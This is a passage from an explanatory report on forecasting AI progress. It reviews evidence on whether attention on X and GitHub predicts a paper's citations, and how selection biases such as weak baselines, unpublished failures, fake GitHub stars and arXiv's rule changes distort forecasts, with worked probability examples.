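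Longer results are harder to judge from an announcement. On 23 August Alpöge claimed on X that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a special kind of geometry that mathematicians had long tried to find or rule out. He attached a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the paper was so badly written that checking it would take a while, although early signs suggested the proof was correct. A forecaster could not treat this claim as settled the next day, which had been possible with the Jacobian counterexample.

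Alpöge's claim in November to have proved the Riemann hypothesis is harder still to check. He posted a four-page statement and the Lean files on his website, but did not announce them on social media or publish a human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he said a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the files contain no extra assumptions. On 20 November, an independent project was still checking about 175,000 files by computer, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The announcement did not specify which version of Claude he had used. Mills says it was an unreleased research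 version, so even a successful check would not show when the public will get a model that can do the same.

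## Whether attention on X and GitHub predicts a paper's influence

Readers could check the Jacobian counterexample in seconds, so it hardly mattered how many people had seen the post. Most papers take hours to assess, and more than a hundred AI preprints appear each day, so a forecaster has to choose which ones to read. One shortcut is to choose by engagement, which means public reactions to a paper or its code, such as likes and reposts on X or stars and forks on GitHub (a fork is a user's own copy of a repository). Since 2011, researchers have tested whether engagement, which builds up within days, predicts citations, which take months.

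### An early success with tweets

In *Can Tweets Predict Citations?*, Eysenbach (2011) followed 55 articles published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* between July 2009 and June 2010. He counted the tweets linking to each article in its first week and looked up its citations 17 to 29 months after publication. Within each issue, he called the top quarter by tweets "highly tweeted" and the top quarter by citations "highly cited".

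Nine of the 12 highly tweeted articles became highly cited, compared with three of the other 43. Precision and recall were both 75 percent, against a base rate of 22 percent. Counting only tweets from the first three days identified the same articles, because attention on Twitter (now X) fades quickly. About 60 percent of the tweets in an article's first two months came on the day of publication or the day after.

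The result looks weaker when all articles are included, not just the top quarter. Rank correlation measures how closely the order by tweets matches the order by citations, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.36 using citation counts from Google Scholar and 0.22 using counts from Scopus, and the Scopus figure could easily be due to chance.

The journal was also an unusually favourable test case. It covers the internet and health, so many of its readers took up Twitter early. It listed its most tweeted articles on its website and automatically tweeted when an article entered the top ten, so early attention brought more. Eysenbach, who worked for the journal's publisher, acknowledged all this and expected far fewer tweets about articles in other journals.

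Later studies disagreed with one another. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) found a strong positive relationship between Twitter activity and citations across 1,599 articles in 20 ecology journals. But a 2015 meta-analysis, summarised in *If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020), found a pooled correlation between tweets and citations close to zero. The high correlations came mostly from small studies.

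*Which papers cited which tweets?* (2020) goes further and calls tweets noise rather than signal, partly because only 2,909 of more than 35 million papers cited one. That count is a poor test of tweets' predictive value, because a researcher who discovers a paper through a tweet will cite the paper and not the tweet.

### Trials that picked papers at random

None of these correlations shows whether tweeting about a paper brings it citations. To test this, researchers have promoted randomly chosen papers and compared them with papers they did not promote.

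*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial closest to ordinary use of X. Eleven life scientists, most with more than 10,000 followers, each tweeted ten papers from a journal in their field. The trial compared each of these papers with four from the same journal and month that the scientists did not tweet. In the five journals with download figures, readers downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted papers had received twice as many tweets as the others, but only slightly more citations.

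*Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial in neurosurgery, with four and a half years of follow-up. The table compares these trials with the one by Tonia and colleagues and two others that Branch and colleagues review.

| Field | Papers promoted | Papers left alone | Promotion | Difference in citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
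| Public health (Tonia and colleagues) | 65 | 65 | blog, Twitter and Facebook, three times | +16% |
| Life sciences (Branch and colleagues) | 110 | 440 | one tweet by a scientist | +7% or +12%, depending on the database |
| Neurosurgery (Schmidt and colleagues) | 89 | 88 | one tweet by the journal | −22% |
| Cardiology | 347 | 347 | tweets and a day of free access | +12% |
| Headache research | 24 | 24 | press releases, graphics and posts on many sites | +11% to +19%, depending on the database |

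The first three differences could be due to chance. The cardiology difference could be too, according to a reanalysis that accounted for how unevenly papers collect citations. In headache research, after a campaign far more intensive than a tweet, two of the three databases showed a barely statistically significant gain.

Trials of this size can miss a modest effect. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 330 to 770 tweeted papers to confirm gains as small as theirs. In neurosurgery, the promoted papers did worse. A tweet is unlikely to discourage researchers from citing a paper, so random assignment had probably given that group fewer citable papers. A chance gap of 22 percent would be large enough to hide a gain of 10 percent.

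One trial did report a large gain in citations. Thirteen accounts promoted papers on heart and chest surgery, and after a year these had gained 3.1 citations each, compared with 0.7 for papers that were not promoted. The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing, accused the trial's report of serious omissions. Branch and colleagues add that an outside reanalysis found no benefit, although the trial's researchers stand by their work.

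A modest gain from tweeting therefore remains possible, but it could not explain Eysenbach's result, in which highly tweeted articles were almost 11 times as likely as the others to become highly cited. None of these trials covered AI papers, and promotion may matter more in AI because researchers rely heavily on X to find preprints.

### Predicting citations without causing them

Tweets can predict citations without causing any if both depend on the paper itself. Branch and colleagues call this explanation "good papers are good".

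Suppose 100 of 1,000 new papers are good. Popular accounts share 60 of the good papers and 45 of the other 900. Half of the good papers and 4 percent of the others later become highly cited, whether or not anyone shared them.

| | Good papers | Other papers | Later highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 60 | 45 | 32 of 105 (30%) |
| Not shared | 40 | 855 | 54 of 895 (6%) |

A shared paper is five times as likely as an unshared one to become highly cited, although sharing has no effect on citations. If the accounts chose papers at random, as in the trials, about 9 percent of both shared and unshared papers would become highly cited.

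A forecaster can use the 30 percent figure without knowing why it holds, as long as people keep sharing papers for the same reasons. If authors began to pay for posts or buy fake engagement, more of the shared papers would be ordinary ones and the figure would fall. Because attention predicts influence mainly through selection, a share from someone who reads papers carefully is more informative than one from an account that shares everything.

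### Papers shared by two AI accounts

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied the X accounts of Aran Komatsuzaki and a curator known as AK. These were the only accounts the team found that regularly share new preprints with a large audience and do not focus on promoting their owners' work. Half of their posts came within a day of the paper appearing on arXiv, and 95 percent came within a week.

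The team collected the papers that the two had shared between December 2018 and October 2023, and looked for a similar unshared paper to compare with each:

1. The other paper had to come from the same year and the same journal or conference, and be free to read.
2. It had to fall in the same band for its number of authors and for its authors' prominence. The team measured prominence by citations and by the h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each).
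3. Among the papers that qualified, a program chose the closest in topic, by converting titles and abstracts into lists of numbers and comparing those.

This produced matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. AK's had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches, and Komatsuzaki's had a median of 31, compared with 12.

Matching can remove only measured differences. The two curators picked papers that struck them, perhaps because of a surprising result, a good demonstration or a model that anyone could download. Other researchers cite papers for the same reasons. Two papers on the same topic, from the same conference and by equally prominent authors, can still differ in all of these. The shared papers had also appeared on arXiv early, while the unshared ones did not have to, so some unshared papers may have had less time to collect citations.

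Weissburg and colleagues tried to allow for hidden differences in quality by using the scores that conference reviewers had given. Shared and unshared papers had similar scores, but scores were available for only 939 of the 7,222 pairs. The team then estimated the effect of sharing as

effect = difference in the share of highly cited papers − difference in the share of highly scored papers

Without the second term, sharing raised a paper's chance of ranking in the top half for citations by 19 percentage points and its chance of ranking in the top tenth by 9 points. Both figures were smaller but still above zero after subtracting the second term.

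This correction assumes that whatever the curators noticed affects review scores as much as it affects citations. But a downloadable model may do little for a paper's score and still bring it many citations, because everyone who uses the model cites the paper. That would make the effect of sharing look too large. The correction also assumes that the posts did not influence the reviewers, but many reviewers could have seen a preprint on X before they scored it, which would make the effect look too small. The study is good evidence that these two people choose papers that go on to do well, but it can't show how many of the extra citations they caused.

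They are also less selective than one might infer from the medians. If the top tenth is drawn from shared and unshared papers combined, a gap of 9 points means that roughly 15 percent of the papers they shared reached it, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others.

### Twenty million journal articles

The broadest evidence comes from Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*. They matched 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019, in all fields, with records of who had mentioned them on Twitter or in the news. Twitter users had mentioned 27.5 percent of the articles, and the news media 3.3 percent.

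Only 7.1 percent of tweeted articles had no citations, compared with 27.3 percent of all articles, which implies that about 35 percent of untweeted articles had none. Tweeted articles were more common than expected above roughly the 60th percentile of citations for their field and year. The pattern held when the team counted only mentions from the year of publication, and when they excluded authors' tweets about their own work.

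A tweet is therefore a sign that a paper will have some readers, but tweets are too common to identify the important papers, because by 2019 a third of new articles got at least one. News coverage was more selective. About 38 percent of the articles in the news were in the top tenth by citations, but few papers get any coverage. Who tweets about a paper is more informative. Scientists with many followers tended to tweet about more highly cited papers than those with few.

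The study leaves out preprints and conference papers, which is its main limitation for AI. Its data also end before the boom in language models.

### GitScholar and the top 1,000 papers

Starring a repository takes no more effort than liking a post, but the people who do it are mostly programmers, and some of them are about to run the code. Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, tested whether this makes GitHub a better guide to AI papers. The team, mostly at Huawei's research laboratory in Switzerland, proceeded as follows:

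1. They found about 444,000 repositories that mention arXiv in their README, the page that introduces a repository.
2. They went through each README's editing history to learn when it first linked to a given paper.
3. They recorded the dates of each repository's stars, forks, issues (problems that users report) and pull requests (changes that users propose).
4. They joined these records to 558,000 arXiv papers in four AI categories, with the dates of the papers' citations and details of their authors.
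5. They trained a neural network to predict how many citations a paper would have exactly one year after it appeared. It made a new prediction for every week of the paper's first year.
6. They ranked 94,525 test papers by predicted citations and counted how many of the first 1,000 were among the 1,000 most cited.

Choosing 1,000 papers at random would find about 11 of the right ones. The proper baseline is a network given each paper's citations to date and its authors' record. Adding the GitHub data to that network raised precision by up to 12 percentage points, or 120 more correct papers in the 1,000. The gain was greatest in the first weeks, when few papers have any citations, and it shrank as citations came in. A network given citations to date and the GitHub data did better than one given citations to date and the authors' record.

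The backtest is stricter than ETO's test of its growth forecasts. The team trained the network on papers published up to March 2023 and tested it on papers from June 2024 onwards, so every outcome used in training was known before the test period began. A small leak of later information may remain, because the team could find only repositories that still existed when it searched. A forecaster at the time would also have seen repositories that have since been deleted.

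Neither network was given the text of the papers. The one without GitHub data had no information about a paper's subject or results, so part of the 12-point gain may reflect facts found in the abstract. A fairer test would add GitHub data to a model that already uses the paper's text.

The stars also belong to repositories, not papers. If the README of a popular software library or a popular reading list mentions a paper, all of that repository's stars count towards the paper. Guandalino and colleagues partly allow for this by also counting the stars a repository gained after it linked to the paper. Even so, a high total may mean only that the keeper of a popular list liked the paper, which is closer to AK's kind of selection than to thousands of programmers trying the code.

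A paper's absence from GitHub may be more informative than its presence. Within a year, 77 percent of the AI papers had a mention in at least one repository, as did nearly all of the top 1 percent by citations. Ignoring the other 23 percent would have meant missing almost none of the most cited papers. However, those mentions had a full year to appear, and some papers surely got theirs because they were already well known. A forecaster who dismissed every paper without a mention after two weeks would miss more of the important ones.

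### Stars compared with likes

Guandalino and colleagues also compared GitHub with Twitter, using a public collection of about 330,000 tweets from 2010 to 2019 that mention arXiv. Nine of the ten most active accounts were bots, and those nine sent about 58 percent of the tweets. Some tweeted every new paper in an arXiv category. Removing the 30 most active bots left 70,000 tweets about 52,000 papers. The team then calculated the rank correlation between papers' engagement and their citations a year later.

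| Papers | Likes on Twitter | Stars on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| To 2019, all fields | −0.103 | 0.259 |
| To 2019, all fields, at least one like or star | 0.035 | 0.272 |
| June 2024 to June 2025, AI only | – | 0.374 |

The negative correlation comes from the many papers that received no likes but went on to collect many citations, perhaps because some bots remained or because their authors had few followers. Without the papers that had no likes, the correlation is close to zero.

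GitHub stars did better in both comparisons, but the two columns cover different papers, and the Twitter data are at least seven years old. X has since changed its owner, its ranking algorithm and many of its users, so these figures can't show whether likes on X predict a paper's influence in 2026. They also don't contradict the study of AK and Komatsuzaki, which looked at two people who choose papers carefully, not at everyone's likes added together.

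The rise from 0.259 to 0.374 may mean that GitHub has become a more reliable guide, as Guandalino and colleagues infer, but the earlier figure covers every field on arXiv, including physics, where GitHub misses almost half of the most cited papers, while the later one covers only AI. The team also counted the recent stars on a single date, 17 June 2025, when a paper from June 2024 had had a year to collect stars and one from the week before only a few days. The figure of 0.374 therefore mixes early signals with late ones, and a forecaster should not expect the same from stars in a paper's first two weeks.

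Even at face value, a correlation of 0.374 is modest. Squaring it gives 0.14, so the papers' ranking by stars accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in their ranking by citations. Guandalino and colleagues recommend using such predictions to roughly sort large numbers of papers, not to judge individual ones.

### From influence to capability

All of these studies predict citations, which measure a paper's influence among researchers. None tests whether engagement predicts that a method will work at scale, that a leading laboratory will adopt it, or that AI systems will improve. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, for example, caused great excitement in 2024, but no leading laboratory is known to have used them in its general-purpose language models.

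A new test of AI systems can collect many GitHub stars and citations without making any model better. A method that cuts training costs by 10 percent may be very valuable to a company but interest few others.

Another obstacle is that very few papers may matter for capability. Suppose ten of the 94,525 papers in GitScholar's test contain a method that will noticeably improve the next generation of models, and all ten are among the 1,000 most cited. Even a perfect forecast of the 1,000 most cited papers would then produce a list in which only 1 paper in 100 mattered for capability.

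Engagement is still a sensible way to decide what to read first. Someone with time for 20 papers a week will probably choose better using GitHub and a few careful curators than by going through arXiv's daily list in order. A busy repository also makes it more likely that other people have run the code, and their reports show whether the method works outside the paper's own tests. Forecasters can use those reports, unlike star counts, as evidence about capability.

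Researchers could use existing data to test whether early GitHub stars predict adoption by leading laboratories, rather than citations. With GitScholar's dates, they could record how many stars each 2023 preprint had after two weeks, then check which of the methods a leading laboratory later said it had used. The results would be incomplete because the laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

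## Selection biases in papers and online discussion

A method passes through a series of filters before a forecaster sees its stars and citations. Someone has to choose to run the experiment, write it up and post it. Other people have to notice it, a platform has to show it to more people, and an analyst has to include it in a dataset. It must also still be online, or in someone's memory, when the forecaster looks for it. Selection bias is the error that arises when passing a filter is related to the outcome. Successes pass most of these filters more easily than failures, which makes forecasts too optimistic, though some filters mainly delay the evidence or distort its growth.

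### Which experiments researchers run and write up

Most researchers can afford to test a method only on small models, where its advantage may be larger than on big ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, with AdamW, the usual one for language models. Earlier papers had claimed that these alternatives train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When the team tuned every optimizer with equal care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

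A speedup of 2 halves the text a model needs to reach a given loss, while a speedup of 1.1 reduces it by only 9 percent. The reduction might be even smaller for the far larger models that leading laboratories train. It may still be useful, since the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, used a version of the optimizer Muon.

Much of the claimed speedup came from comparisons with poorly tuned existing methods. Several papers used GPT-3's AdamW settings for a much smaller model. Changing one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast.

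Researchers can produce a weak baseline without meaning to. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) suggests that researchers tune their own optimizer best because they know it best. Lion's developers found that their optimizer beat AdamW. Sophia's developers then tested all three optimizers on a small model and ranked Sophia first, AdamW second and Lion last.

The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from a neighbouring field. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver, 76 reported that machine learning was faster. Sixty of those 76 used a weak baseline. Some compared a rough machine-learning solution with a much more accurate standard one, and others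 chose a slow standard solver. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard solver was faster in seven. In two of the other three, a claimed thousandfold speedup fell to sevenfold.

The study also measured how often researchers leave out unfavorable results. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are known to be much slower than standard solvers on these problems. In a sample of 60 papers on them, 8 percent reported the speed comparison in the abstract and 12 percent reported it anywhere in the paper. Of the 76 papers that reported outperforming a standard solver, 80 percent did so in the abstract.

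*Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" for literature of this kind:

gap = share of published claims presented as successes − share that hold up

For the fluid-flow papers, the first share is 76 of 82, or 93 percent. Suppose all 14 wins against strong baselines hold up, along with 18 (three in ten) of the 60 wins against weak ones. The second share is then 32 of 82, or 39 percent, and the gap is 54 percentage points. This estimate is rough because McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose well-known papers on simple problems for their reruns. The gap may be smaller in parts of AI where everyone uses the same tests. But a language model that learns from such papers how often new methods succeed will greatly overestimate the rate.

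According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers seldom publish failures because reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, they attract few citations, and funders prefer good news. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96 percent of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44 percent of Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone has the results. Researchers may choose that format for riskier ideas, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference.

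A published failure can also mislead. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) tested a deepfake detector with extra components that analyse the frequencies in an image. The detector first seemed worse than its baseline, but the deficit disappeared under a different training procedure. With matched training, the extra components made no detectable difference.

Companies can choose which scores to publish, as well as which papers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. In the team's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the score, which would raise an expected win rate of 50 percent to 64 percent. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same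 leaderboard, but their account of Meta's testing does not depend on the simulation.

### Machine-written papers and arXiv's new rules

AI tools have made papers much easier to produce, so the number of papers is now a less reliable measure of the amount of research. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

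AI research has probably not grown nearly that fast. Some of the increase may come from researchers using AI to finish sound papers sooner, some from papers that nobody checked properly, and some from authors choosing the cs.AI label more readily. The totals do not separate these causes. A forecaster who treats the whole increase as growth in research will overestimate how fast AI topics are growing.

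arXiv has responded with three rule changes in a year, and each one changes what a count of preprints measures:

| Date | New rule | Likely effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Reviews and position papers in computer science need prior acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference | Surveys appear months later or not at all |
| May 2026 | Authors who post unchecked AI-generated text face a one-year ban | Fewer careless papers, and some authors disappear for a year |
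| 1 October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers per calendar month | Papers move to later months, to co-authors' accounts or to other sites |

arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first rule, after what The Decoder describes as a flood of such articles, many of them AI-generated. For the ban, moderators look for unmistakable signs such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text, and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, according to ETV Bharat (2026). After the ban, authors need peer-reviewed acceptance before they can post again.

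The monthly limit includes rejected papers but counts only against the person who uploads them, so a group of four can still submit eight papers a month if each member uploads two. It should mainly affect people who work alone or upload for their whole group. If cs.AI receives fewer papers in late 2026, the limit could be the cause, so the drop would be weak evidence that researchers are losing interest in AI.

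The 2025 rule also makes survey counts a less reliable sign of a topic's maturity. Ofer and colleagues found that biomedical topics with many reviews relative to original research tended to decline. Anyone who looks for the same pattern in AI by counting surveys on arXiv will find fewer after October 2025, regardless of what has happened to the topic, and may mistake mature topics for young ones.

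Further breaks in the paper counts are likely, since arXiv calls the monthly limit a stopgap. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the limit has intensified the debate about how to protect the literature from low-quality papers. A topic's share of one month's papers is safer to use than its raw count, but only if the rules affect all topics equally.

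### Who posts about AI, and what X shows

People who post about AI are unrepresentative of those who study or use it. They are probably younger than most users, more often male, and more likely to work in software. Public discussion is therefore likely to cover a new model's programming ability within hours, and its usefulness to an accountant or a nurse much later, if at all. A forecaster who relies on posts may overestimate overall progress because she has mostly read about programming.

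People who write about AI have incentives to make strong claims. Authors want readers and jobs, and X pays some popular accounts based on engagement. "This changes everything" and "this is a fraud" spread better than "this is 3 percent better on one test". When someone tries a new method and finds it useless, the result usually isn't interesting enough to post.

The figures from the fluid-flow papers give an idea of how large this bias could be. Suppose 100 people try a new model on a task and it works for 20 of them. If 80 percent of those who succeed and 8 percent of those who fail post about it, readers will see 16 successes and about six failures, so the model will appear to work 71 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. Nobody has shown that people post at these rates, but the bias would be large even if the real difference were much smaller.

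Weak results often get wide attention. In McGreivy and Hakim's list of 76 reported wins, only one of the ten most cited papers had a fair comparison. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, which are less likely to be noticed.

X's ranking algorithm determines how many people see a post. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) measured how many views posts received, adjusted for the popularity of the accounts that posted them. In a collection of posts about the war in Ukraine, those with a link to another website had about one-eighth the median visibility of the others. In a collection about the 2024 US election, they had about one-quarter. The team could not inspect the algorithm, so part of the difference may have another cause.

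If posts about AI receive the same treatment, a post that links to a preprint or repository will reach fewer people than one with a screenshot of the paper's best chart. Likes would then favour claims that readers can't easily check. Like counts would also be hard to compare between authors. In the Ukraine collection, two similarly popular news outlets differed twelvefold in median visibility.

### Bought GitHub stars

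People can also buy attention. Merchants sell GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched five and a half years of GitHub records for two patterns:

- An account stars a single repository and does almost nothing else.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same repositories, at least ten of them, within short periods.

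The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024. To identify deliberate campaigns, the team looked for repositories that had gained more than 50 fake stars in a single month, with fake stars making up more than half of that month's new stars. Fake stars also had to make up over a tenth of the repository's total. This left 18,617 repositories. The method caught 81 percent of the repositories in a known malware campaign, but some of the others it flagged may have been flagged wrongly.

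Fake stars never exceeded about 1 percent of all new stars in a month, but they are concentrated in repositories gaining many stars, where a forecaster might look for something new. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.66 percent of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Most repositories with campaigns contained malware or spam. The team classified 580 of those still online, and AI was the largest category after spam, with 96 repositories. Many of these accompanied academic papers or start-ups' products. Very few AI projects on GitHub have even ten stars, so a small purchase of stars is enough to make an obscure project stand out.

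Any gain in real stars from buying fake ones is small and brief. A 1 percent rise in fake stars was associated with a 0.07 percent rise in real stars the next month, about a fifth of the rise associated with the same increase in real stars. After two months, repositories with more fake stars gained fewer real ones. The distortion is therefore greatest in the first weeks, when GitHub data added most to GitScholar's citation forecasts. Issues and pull requests are harder to fake, and repositories with fake-star campaigns had very few of them.

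### What analysts can collect and what survives

Few analysts can collect posts on X at scale, because the platform has restricted academics' access to its data since June 2023 and now charges for it. Galeazzi and colleagues used two collections that others had made, which is one reason their evidence on ranking is about politics, not AI. GitScholar's tweets end in 2019, and a few bots posted most of them. An analyst without a budget can still follow accounts by hand, but she will tend to choose people she already knows, who may share her views.

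Discussion in Chinese is even harder to collect. Much of it takes place on WeChat, Zhihu and other services that are difficult to search from outside, and most studies in this field use English text. The problem is smaller for papers, since Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek publish their main technical reports in English. But users' complaints, job advertisements and rumours may never reach a forecaster who reads only English, so she will tend to notice Chinese work late and underestimate how many groups are close to a result.

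Even data that looks the same in every language, such as star counts, may need Chinese sources to explain it. In 2021 the Chinese database company OceanBase offered gifts to people who starred its repository, and its technology chief later apologised. He and colleagues cite a WeChat article as their source for the incident.

Researchers in some countries may also post to arXiv more often than those in others. Nesta warned of this in its analysis of data up to 2017, which found that China had more than doubled its share of well-cited papers in the fields that used deep learning most. If Chinese researchers posted to arXiv less often than others, the true increase could have been larger or smaller, depending on whether they were becoming more or less likely to post there.

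By January 2025, 90 percent of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were no longer on GitHub, compared with 5 percent of ordinary repositories with at least 50 stars. A backtest that uses only surviving repositories, as GitScholar's did, may therefore make stars look more reliable than they were.

Leaderboards also drop models. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models dropped without being listed as retired, 64 percent were open, and their scores had become less reliable. People are similarly selective when they look back at research, searching for the papers behind famous advances and forgetting equally promising ones that led nowhere.

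### An example with 1,000 methods

Suppose researchers post 1,000 new methods, of which 100 will work at scale. People widely discuss 80 percent of the methods that work and 20 percent of those that don't.

| | Work at scale | Do not | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely discussed | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Not widely discussed | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

An analyst who learned about past methods from X and newsletters knows only the first row. Suppose she reads a preprint that appeared an hour ago and that nobody has discussed yet. From her records she gives it a 31 percent chance of working, but the right figure is 10 percent.

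Discussion is still informative. If people widely discuss the preprint over the next two weeks, its chance of success rises to 31 percent. The likelihood ratio measures how informative the discussion is, by comparing how probable the evidence is if the event will happen with how probable it is if the event will not. Here the ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, which raises the odds of success from 100:900 to 400:900, a probability of 31 percent. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or ¼, which lowers the probability to 2.7 percent.

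The analyst could make the error much worse by counting the discussion twice. If she mistook 31 percent for the base rate and multiplied the odds by 4 because people were discussing the preprint, she would reach 64 percent, even though the 31 percent was already conditional on the method being widely discussed.

This reasoning holds only if the discussion comes before the success. If people start discussing a method only after a laboratory has used it in a large model, the 80 percent figure reflects news coverage and has no value as a forecast. The analyst should therefore record discussion of every method at the same point, such as two weeks after posting.

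### When merit and fame seem to conflict

Attention can also make two unrelated qualities look related. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers are technically strong, 200 have a famous author, and famous authors' papers are strong as often as everyone else's, 20 percent of the time. Either quality attracts attention.

| Paper | Number | Chance of attention | Papers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, famous author | 40 | 90% | 36 |
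| Strong, unknown author | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| Weak, famous author | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| Weak, unknown author | 640 | 5% | 32 |

Of the 116 noticed papers by famous authors, 36 (31 percent) are strong, compared with 80 of the 112 (71 percent) by unknown authors. The percentages differ because a weak paper by an unknown author hardly ever gets noticed. An analyst who sees only the noticed papers could easily conclude, wrongly, that fame makes researchers careless. Statisticians call this collider bias.

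Within a feed, a paper by an unknown author is more likely to be strong than one by a famous group, which is useful for choosing what to read. The same relation misleads an analyst who applies it to papers outside the feed, for instance by marking down a famous group's new preprint before anyone has reacted to it.

The effect depends on how merit and fame combine to attract attention. If each multiplied the chance of attention by four, the chance would be 5 percent with neither, 20 percent with one and 80 percent with both. Half of the noticed papers in each group would then be strong, and no false relation between merit and fame would appear. If the chance with both were higher than 80 percent, the two would seem to go together. The analyst can't tell which case applies from the noticed papers alone.

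### Remedies and what they assume

A forecaster can keep changes in who gets noticed from affecting her results by using a fixed panel, a set of accounts or papers that she chooses in advance and follows in full, whether or not anything interesting happens. She might draw 200 preprints at random from arXiv's listings for January 2027 and check each one a year later. If the panel consists of X accounts, she should read each account's full list of posts, because X's ranking determines what appears in the main feed.

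This assumes that the panel represents what she wants to forecast and continues to do so. If she picks accounts because their past predictions came true, some will just have been lucky. Members may also leave X or join a company that forbids them to discuss their work.

She can learn about methods that nobody discusses by sampling them at random. In the example, a sample of 100 from the 740 undiscussed methods would contain two or three successes on average, with about a 5 percent chance of containing none. Averaging the sample's success rate with the rate for discussed methods, weighted by the number of methods in each group, gives an estimate close to the true 10 percent.

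She has to find out which methods in the sample work, but often nobody has tried an obscure method at scale. She can't count an untested method as a failure, so she may have to run the tests herself, which limits the size of the sample.

Reweighting corrects the figures without collecting new cases. Each observed method gets a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of being observed

In the example, each of the 80 discussed successes counts as 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 methods, for a total of 100. Each of the 180 discussed failures counts as 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 methods, for a total of 900. The estimated success rate is then 100 in 1,000, which matches the true rate.

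The analyst needs to know how likely people are to discuss a success and how likely they are to discuss a failure, and she can learn this only from data that include undiscussed methods. If she guessed that people discuss 40 percent of failures instead of 20 percent, her estimate of the success rate would be 18 percent. If she gave every method the average probability of being discussed, 26 percent, her estimate would stay at 31 percent.

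Analysts usually estimate the probability that a paper will be discussed from facts available when it appears, such as its topic and its authors' prominence. This works only if, among papers alike in those respects, those that succeed are no more likely to be discussed than those that fail. That assumption will usually be wrong, because readers also respond to a paper's merit, which these facts barely reflect.

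Archived snapshots preserve evidence that people later delete or edit. GHArchive, the public record that He and colleagues used, keeps the dates of stars and forks even for repositories that no longer exist, but not their files. A forecaster can save posts, view counts and leaderboards on the day she makes a forecast. For older material, she depends on other people's archives, which may have saved famous pages more often than obscure ones.

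Recording forecasts in advance prevents hindsight from changing them, as long as every forecast stays in the record. Someone who records twenty forecasts and later shows only the best five recreates the problem of unpublished failures. A record can reveal bias in the evidence behind the forecasts but does not remove it. If the analyst in the example gave 100 new preprints a 31 percent chance each and only ten succeeded, she would have good reason to lower her next forecasts.

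### Results that nobody outside a company can see

None of these remedies can recover an experiment that a company keeps secret. It has zero probability of being observed, so it can't be weighted or appear in a panel, sample or archive. The same is true of experiments that nobody could afford to run.

Secret results can distort a forecast in either direction. If a laboratory has already made a method work, outsiders will forecast that success too late. Outsiders may also rate a method too highly because they think it is untested, when three laboratories have tried it and given up.

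The forecaster can work out how much the secret results could matter. Suppose she knows that 100 of 1,000 public methods work and guesses that companies have tried 250 more in private. The overall success rate is then between 8 percent (100 in 1,250), if none of the private methods work, and 28 percent (350 in 1,250), if they all do. Better public data would not narrow that range, which also depends on her guess of 250.

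## Turning the signals into dated probabilities

After collecting papers, posts and rumours, a forecaster has to estimate how likely an event is by a given date. The calculation is short, and most of the effort goes into asking a question with a clear answer and finding out which pieces of evidence repeat one another.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 she is following a new optimizer for training language models. Its preprint appeared six months earlier. She could proceed as follows:

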